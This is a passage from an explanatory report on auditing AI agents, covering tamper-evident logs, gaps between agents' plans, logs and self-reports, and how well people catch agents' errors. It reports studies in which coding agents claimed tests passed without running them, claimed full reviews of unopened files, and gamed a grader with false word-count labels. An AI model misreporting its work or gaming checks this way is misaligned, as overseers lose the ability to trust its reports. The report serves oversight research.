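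For the manufacturer's £5,000 rule, a separate approval system should therefore record the manager's decision together with the payee and the amount. Otherwise, the agent could log an approval that she never gave or use her approval of one payment for another. Even a perfect record would not show whether she understood what she was approving.

### Rebuilding the chain and using a witness

The company that holds a log can rebuild it. To remove entry 2 from the three-entry chain, it deletes the entry, changes the previous hash stored in entry 3 to 7c1e, the hash of entry 1, and recalculates entry 3's own hash. The new chain passes every check. If the company holds the signing key, it can sign the new version too.

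The open-source Python package halo-record, by Brian Kuan, records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. Its main limit is that a company that keeps its own chain could delete an embarrassing day's records and recalculate the rest without leaving any inconsistency, according to Help Net Security's article *Halo-record*. The package's project page, *halo-record*, calls it "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is accurate only if somebody outside the company has kept evidence of the earlier version.

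That outsider, called a witness, stores the count of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. Suppose it stores a count of 12,000 and the latest hash at six in the morning. If the company later deletes one of those entries, only 11,999 of them remain. If it adds a false entry to restore the count, the hash at position 12,000 no longer matches the stored one. The log can keep growing because the witness only has to check position 12,000 again. The witness doesn't need to see any invoices or emails.

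A witness run by the company can reassure the company but not its customers. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work by selling a witness service. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that stays under its operator's control.

The company can still tamper with the log between the witness's visits. The invoice agent writes about 1,500 entries an hour, so if the witness visits hourly, the company could remove up to about 1,500 entries before the witness stores a hash that covers them. A dishonest company could also keep two logs and show one to the witness and the other to an auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, deals with such split views by having several independent witnesses sign the same version before anyone accepts it.

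An intruder who takes over the logging machine is easier to guard against than a dishonest owner. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, describes a chain in which each entry also carries a code calculated with a secret key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key. After each entry, the logging machine replaces its current key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. Since nobody can reverse a hash, an intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge entries written before the break-in. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from the first and will detect any changed or missing entries.

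No such method protects entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey also note that cryptography can only reveal deletion, and that preventing it requires storage that physically cannot erase data. They designed their method for machines that are often offline. If a fast and reliable connection is always available, they recommend sending each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written. Most agents already need a connection to reach their model, so the manufacturer's scaffold could send each entry straight to a server where neither the agent nor the accounts department can change it.

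### A system with every layer

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques and measures what each one contributes. Its recorder intercepts each tool call and adds an entry to a hash chain, with much the same fields as the invoice agent's. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and hashes its root together with the result from the previous batch. It then publishes the new 32-byte result on a blockchain, which takes the place of the witness because it is a public database that many independent computers maintain and that is very hard to rewrite.

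To test the system, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted or swapped entries, and also created forks, in which a second log starts with the same entries as the first and then diverges. The table gives the share of attacks that each version detected.

| Version | Edited | Deleted | Reordered | Forked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
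| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because this system stores each entry's hash only in the next one. The forks are the closest test of a company rebuilding its own chain, because both versions are internally consistent. Only publication exposed the forks. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, since each rests on ten attempts and the outcomes follow almost directly from the design.

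The system needed little time or storage. Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the plain log's 20.3 microseconds would be necessary anyway, so the paper overstates the added time when it gives it as 47.6. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing a batch for publication.

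Bindschaedler and colleagues project that publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. One of the manufacturer's nights would cost about 28 cents on the cheaper network or $826 on Ethereum. A batch would fill every four minutes, so an entry would wait roughly that long for outside protection. Larger batches cost less but leave entries unprotected for longer.

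Most of these measurements come from synthetic workloads on one computer, and Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against simpler kinds of witness. They accept that a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper when both sides agree on an auditor in advance. The manufacturer would probably need a blockchain only in a dispute with another company when neither trusted the other's choice of witness. It would still have to keep the log entries, because the blockchain holds only their hashes.

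### Finding entries that nobody wrote

*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry for the chain to protect. Zhao illustrates this with a signed and chained log that passes every check and records three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot tell which happened until another record shows who sent the email. Giving each agent its own account makes such cases easier to settle.

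Zhao also proves that the agent's log alone could not have established that every email was approved. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In the second, it also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "every email was approved" would be wrong in the second. Signatures, chains and witnesses do not help, because they protect the same two entries in both histories. Proving a violation takes less evidence, since a single email in the gateway's record is enough if a complete record of approvals contains no approval for that email.

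Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness. They added a hash chain to the log of a scaffold called aider and made aider falsify the log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the scaffold exposed every falsification. The ledger recorded the messages between scaffold and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing it with the log showed what the log had left out and what had been invented or changed.

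In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. It also found gaps in logs that nobody had tampered with. In 19 of 28 runs with SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold that the researchers had not modified, the scaffold refused tool calls from the model, for example because the model had requested several at once, and logged neither the request nor the refusal.

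The tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The researchers also ran the ledger themselves, so a sceptic would have to trust them instead of the scaffold. They partly addressed this by obtaining the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, which matched the ledger exactly. A company could use such copies as an outside record, unless it had asked its provider not to keep any.

An accurate record of everything the model received can still contain falsehoods. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues altered the results of software tests before the model or the log received them, so that any failed test appeared to have passed. The ledger's copy of the model's messages contained the same false result. The part of the ledger that recorded the programs themselves exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

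For the invoice agent, the manager can match the payments in the log with the bank's records by reference number, and the emails with the mail server's list of sent emails. She should look for payments missing from either the log or the bank's records, because a payment that appears only in the log may never have happened. This check covers only actions that leave a record in another system. It also doesn't reveal errors such as a misread discount clause, because the log and the bank's records show the same wrong amount.

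## What agents leave out of their own reports

The accounts manager reads the agent's self-report before she opens the log or the bank's records. Many agents also state a plan before they act. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked both plans and reports against the log, because the model writes the plan and the report but not the log.

The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, and used a small language model to pick out planned steps and claims from the agents' prose. To compare the prose with the tool calls, they sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types of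 action: reading, writing, executing (running commands or tests), using the network, orchestrating (managing task lists or sub-agents) and other.

### Measuring the gaps

Let P be the list of actions in the plan, L the list in the log and R the list in the report, and let |P|, |L| and |R| be their lengths. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in two lists in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The study's three main measures are:

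- Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- Omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim in the report refers to) / |L|
- Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. Repair runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose the invoice agent plans to read an invoice, record it in the ledger and run a script that checks the ledger's totals. It reads the invoice, reads the order, records the invoice in the ledger and downloads an exchange rate, but never runs the script. It then reports that it recorded the invoice and checked the totals.

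| Record | Actions |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Read, read, write, network |
| Report | Write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The report's first claim matches the ledger entry and its second matches nothing in the log, so the report covers one of four log entries and omission is 0.75. Both reported actions appear in the plan (2/2) but only one appears in the log (1/2), so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent had claimed only the ledger entry, repair would have been 0 but omission would still have been 0.75, so the false claim doesn't affect omission.

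### What the reports contained

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. In a second test, a language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. Its lists scored an average of 0.202 against the real logs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and invented actions lower the score. A reader could therefore rebuild about a fifth of the log, and only as types of action, without details such as which files the agent edited.

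Both figures depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the study matches each claim to at most one log entry, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93 for omission. A claim such as "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as a reference to one action. The 9.4% fairly measures how few actions a report mentions individually, but it understates how much of the work a report can describe.

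The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so incomplete reports were also not a sign of bad work.

Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log. An agent that finds something unexpected should change its plan, so dropped steps aren't necessarily a fault, and divergence from the plan did not predict whether a developer later corrected the code. But the reader of the report needs to know about the change. Reports were not skewed towards the plan in general. Median repair, which measures this skew, was 0 across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report. However, repair tended to be higher when the work diverged further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

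Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any series of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be above 0. As divergence rises, higher repair becomes possible. Even reports picked at random would probably show some drift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three lists. This barely changed the result, but it does not remove the effect. They could measure the effect by swapping in reports from other sessions and recalculating. The drift is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests.

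### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

About 63% of the claims in the reports described an action, such as posting a comment, and 32% described an outcome, such as "all tests pass". A reader can match an action claim to the tool call that carried it out. To verify an outcome claim, the reader has to find a tool call that checked the outcome. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. The tests might well have passed, but the agent had no evidence that they did because it never ran them. In another session, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to the project's shared copy, but the log contained no command that would send them.

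The bank's reference numbers can support an action claim such as "I scheduled 1,912 payments." To trust an outcome claim such as "The ledger agrees with the bank," the manager needs a log entry showing that the agent compared the ledger with the bank's records and what the result was.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how many claims lacked support by having a language model compare them with the log. They then judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The verdicts matched 56% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model was more lenient than the researchers, marking 67% of the claims as supported compared with their 36%. It accepted 37 claims that they rejected and rejected seven that they accepted.

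Because the check failed, the model's verdicts can't be used to estimate how often reports are false. The model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but the researchers treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The model's leniency also affects the omission results, because it matched many of the claims to actions. Crediting reports with too many actions lowers measured omission, while allowing only one match per claim raises it.

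### How often reports are false

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another checked the results. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ inside companies.

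Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user was waiting on. Another reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output down to the number of files checked, which showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors. A later check found one.

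*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 20,574 sessions, including most of SWE-chat. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. An episode counts only if the developer noticed the problem and mentioned it, so the figure leaves out any false report that the developer believed.

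Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of such episodes fell while the share involving inaccurate reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than honest reporting, because correct code is easier to measure. But the rise was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions. Some of the rise may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of the episodes.

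False reports also occur outside programming. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the company's database. Among the tasks they failed, agents claimed success on 45% of airline tasks and 47% of retail tasks, but only 3% of telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. An independent check may prevent or correct false claims, though the telecom tasks could also differ in other ways.

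Agents may also claim success after seeing evidence of failure. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts. A model given only the last images Claude Code had received identified 70.2% of these false claims.

Agents did better in other tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the project's tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) placed agents in small projects that each offered a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most of the fourteen configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. These were small coding jobs, where an agent can easily check its work. An overnight run of 2,000 invoices is longer and more repetitive, so these results offer the accounts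 manager little reassurance.

### When leaving things out misleads

One objection to measuring omission is that every report has to omit things, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports are inevitably much shorter than logs. The manager doesn't need to hear about 2,000 routine order lookups, but she does need to hear about the forty order numbers that the agent guessed. An omission matters if knowing about it would change what she does. The omission score can't identify the omissions that matter because it gives a routine lookup the same weight as a deleted file.

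In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents fail to mention that part of a job remains undone. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. The files were small enough in total for every model to read them all. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line found only in that file reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

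The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table shows how many of these the agents failed to report.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest. In the other 622 incomplete runs, 80.4% of the total, the agent did not warn the user. A sentence such as "I did not open 14 of the 60 files" would have been enough.

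The percentages don't apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model classified the reports, but software measured which files each agent had touched.

Delegation did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use sub-agents. The agents covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of each model's reports did not disclose the gap. The invoice agent hands its payments to a sub-agent, so its morning report could repeat the sub-agent's false claim.

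Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a manager with limited time should spend it checking claims of success.

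### Training models to report honestly

Training may cause false reports by rewarding work that looks finished. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that reviews 46 files and claims 60 can score as well as one that reviews all 60, and better than one that admits to 46. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would instead encourage agents to leave things out, since saying less is a way to avoid errors.

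OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model's honesty separately from its work. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut earns a reward for the confession and doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

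A model could also try to deceive the judge of its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of passing, an honest one earns more on average as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. It probably will, because a model that cheated can show exactly how, and the judge only has to verify that admission.

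OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

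Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of answers, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misbehaviour.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit breaking an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which covered sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

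According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from models that were confused or had not detected their mistake. A confession might therefore reveal the invoice agent's forty guesses but not its misreading of the discount rule, which it had not detected. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly yet omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has tested it on a small scale. Because the model also writes the confession, the manager would still have to check it against the log.

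Developers have begun to cover overclaiming in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

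A model that improves in its developer's own tests may still write poor reports on long jobs. In the file-review tasks, 59% of Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews had misleading reports, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate for the three GPT-5.6 models combined was 93.6%, although OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to admit failure on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues asked for ordinary reports, so their results do not show how well confessions would have worked.

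### A morning report the manager can check

For now, a company can get better reports by changing what it asks the agent to include. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent reporting a task as complete state what the claim covers, the conditions under which it checked the work, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. A report of this kind for one of the invoice agent's nights might look like this.

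| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Scheduled 1,912 payments and held 88 invoices for query | Log entries for each invoice; bank's list of payments |
| Verified | The ledger's total for the night agrees with the bank's | Comparison at 05:58, entry 11,950 |
| Not verified | Whether any invoice repeats one from an earlier night | No search for duplicates in the log |
| Deviation | Scheduled 62 payments without checking delivery, because the delivery system was down from 02:10 to 02:25 | Errors and payments in entries 6,250 to 6,624 |
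| Assumption | Could not read 40 order numbers, so used each supplier's latest order | List of the 40 payments, with images of the invoices |
| Assumption | Took "early payment" to mean within 30 days, and deducted 2% from 640 payments | Instructions v12; list of the 640 payments |
| Irreversible | The bank has already sent 31 payments, and 88 emails have gone to suppliers | Bank reference numbers; mail server's records |
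| Unfinished | 88 suppliers have not yet answered | List of invoices and questions |

The manager can read this in a few minutes and know where to start. She can check the forty guesses against the images and cancel any wrong payments that the bank has not yet sent. If the contracts define early payment as within ten days, she can spot the mistake from a single line. Without that line, she could find it only by noticing that hundreds of payments were slightly too low.

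The model should write as little of this report as possible. Software can count the payments, emails and errors from the log and the outside records, add the links, and list the checks that the instructions require but the log does not contain. That list would produce the "not verified" entry even if the agent would have left it out.

Only the agent can report some of its assumptions, and it may not recognise them as assumptions. If it considers only one meaning of "early payment", it may not report which meaning it used. The company can reduce this risk by telling the agent to state, in its own words, every rule that changed an amount, including rules it had no doubt about. The company should also require an entry under every heading, even if it is "none", because a false "none" is easier to check than a missing section.

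Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reports of this kind lead people to make better decisions. The manufacturer could at least test whether its agent fills in the report honestly. It could add ten invoices with illegible order numbers to a night's batch, with the payments blocked, and count how many appear under "assumption" in the morning's report.

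## How well people find errors in an agent's finished work

Links to the evidence in a report help the accounts manager only if she notices what is wrong when she follows them. In the experiments that tested this, people missed roughly half of the unflagged errors and were often confident about work they had misjudged.

### Small errors in a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees each use a browser agent to run three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or start again. Even so, person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

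In the failed pizza order, the shopper had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added, and the shopper believed it, but the cart held only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the error.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

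An agent that estimates a youth price makes the same kind of error as the invoice agent that guessed forty order numbers. The final figure is plausible, so readers won't doubt it unless they know that part of it is a guess.

### Three displays of a finished run

Participants found the original trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays, each of which linked to screenshots:

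- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened the evidence.
- The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve employees, eight of them from the earlier study, then judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace.

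| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification display gave the best results but took the longest. Its users went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. Some said they could not fit the pieces together without the order of events.

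These figures are only a rough guide to which display is best. The gap between 39% and 65% is about six verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder.

The researchers wrote the displays by hand and followed the agent's account, even where it was false. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A product that built such a checklist from the agent's text would have the same weakness, and the accounts manager would see a tick beside "discount applied according to contract" whether or not it was true.

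### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For their controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification display with the full trace and linked every requirement and assumption to the step behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
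|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time for all verdicts | 232.9 s | 221.3 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people spotted a wrong answer | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread between individual results:

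g = J × (new average − original average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures the spread in people's times, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took 41.2 seconds less on average with the new display. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives an effect of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. If the times follow a bell curve, the average person with the new display was faster than about 74% of people with the original one. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

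The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat several verdicts from one person as if they came from different people, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

The accuracy result is worse than 0.18 suggests. The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from two right answers that people rejected with the original display. With the new display, people who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident that it was right. This could make the new display worse for the accounts manager, because a reviewer who feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague.

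The experiment may understate how much a good display can help, because participants could use the browser and many redid the job themselves, which would reduce the difference between the two displays. But several said they would not make that effort in everyday work, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors with either display.

### Defects that pass every visible check

In the controlled study, every participant knew that the answer might be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a setting closer to ordinary work, where the aim was to finish a job with the agent's help. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose first solution the researchers controlled. Two of those first solutions were correct, two had a blatant defect and two had a silent defect.

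A blatant defect made the supplied checks fail and had a comment explaining the problem, while a silent defect passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, so they could hardly overlook a blatant defect. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct solution.

One task was to total a club member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge exposed the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

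Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defective solutions they handed in. The researchers reconstructed what people had done in each task.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
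| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Almost everyone checked something, and most failures came from checking the wrong thing. In 23 tasks, people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without specifying what to look for. In five others, they tested a reasonable risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had a result on the screen that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant.

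The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Their confidence was almost the same in both cases. Their own reports of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, since the same person tended to report more thorough checking on the task where they caught the defect.

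Knowledge of the work helped too. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in accounting, the manufacturer should give the morning review to someone who knows the suppliers' contracts well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

### Answering a question and judging a result

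A better display can help much more than it did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram of linked actions and colours the failed ones red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the agent's ordinary text log. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With VibeTrace, people answered 95% correctly in an average of 44.0 seconds, compared with 76% in 99.7 seconds with the log.

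The results most likely differ because the tasks differ. A reader who is asked where an error lies knows that there is one, and the correct location is among the options. Someone who has to judge a finished result must first decide whether to suspect anything, then work out which requirement to test and what would count as evidence. That evidence may not be in the trace. For the invoice agent's discount rule, for example, the correct reading of "early payment" is in the supplier's contract.

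The red markings also help only with actions that fail. When the invoice agent misread the discount clause, every lookup returned a result and the bank accepted every payment, so a diagram of that night would show none of the 640 wrong payments in red.

Other findings fit this explanation. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the same people used the same software throughout, and whether they found a defect depended heavily on whether a check had failed. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people may have confirmed errors faster with the new display, but they did not find more. Yan and colleagues watched eight expert users at work and saw them open the diagram to answer particular questions rather than read a run from beginning to end.

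However, the studies differ in other ways. A plain text log may be harder to read than the browser agent's trace, with its screenshots and summaries, which would have given VibeTrace more room to improve on it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group of people the same traces and ask half of them where the error is and the other half whether the work is right. None of these studies did this, so for now the 95% figure is good evidence that a display can help a manager answer a question she already has, such as which payments failed during a bank outage, but not that she will think to question the discounts.

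### What developers choose to check

Outside experiments, reviewers also have to decide how much of the work to look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, nearly all of them several times a week. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Most of the developers never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it ran, and those who looked at its logs usually only skimmed them. The developers discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other form of oversight.

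The depth of review depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Between these extremes, people made spot checks. One developer opened the list of changes and checked the key features first, then smaller matters. Others became suspicious when a run or conversation went on unusually long.

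Spot checks of this kind sensibly use the developer's knowledge of where things tend to go wrong, but they favour places that already look important or odd. The misread discount clause would not stand out, because each payment was only 2% too low and the run took its usual time. A random sample of invoices would at least give ordinary-looking payments a chance of being checked.

Two difficulties make people more selective. Developers understand an agent's code less well than their own, and one spent quite some time changing a font size because the agent had written the program. When developers ask the agent for a correction, they have to review the work again because the agent may have changed other parts. The accounts manager would face the same problem if she told the agent to redo 640 payments and it also altered some of the others.

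Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers use shortcuts to keep the work manageable. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, though code with silent defects can also pass. Five of the 17 developers relied heavily on the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, although coding agents in the SWE-chat sessions dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, recorded how experienced people describe their habits and didn't measure how many errors those habits let through.

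### Why a reasonable process invites trust

Half of the people who accepted a wrong answer in the display study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explained at least once that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People using the flowchart, the display that focused most on the process, scored lowest when the agent's answer was wrong.

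A summary of an agent's process often looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, because the error is in a detail of one step that the summary leaves out. "Opened the invoice, found the order, applied the discount, scheduled the payment" describes a night's work equally well whether the agent read the discounts correctly or misread them.

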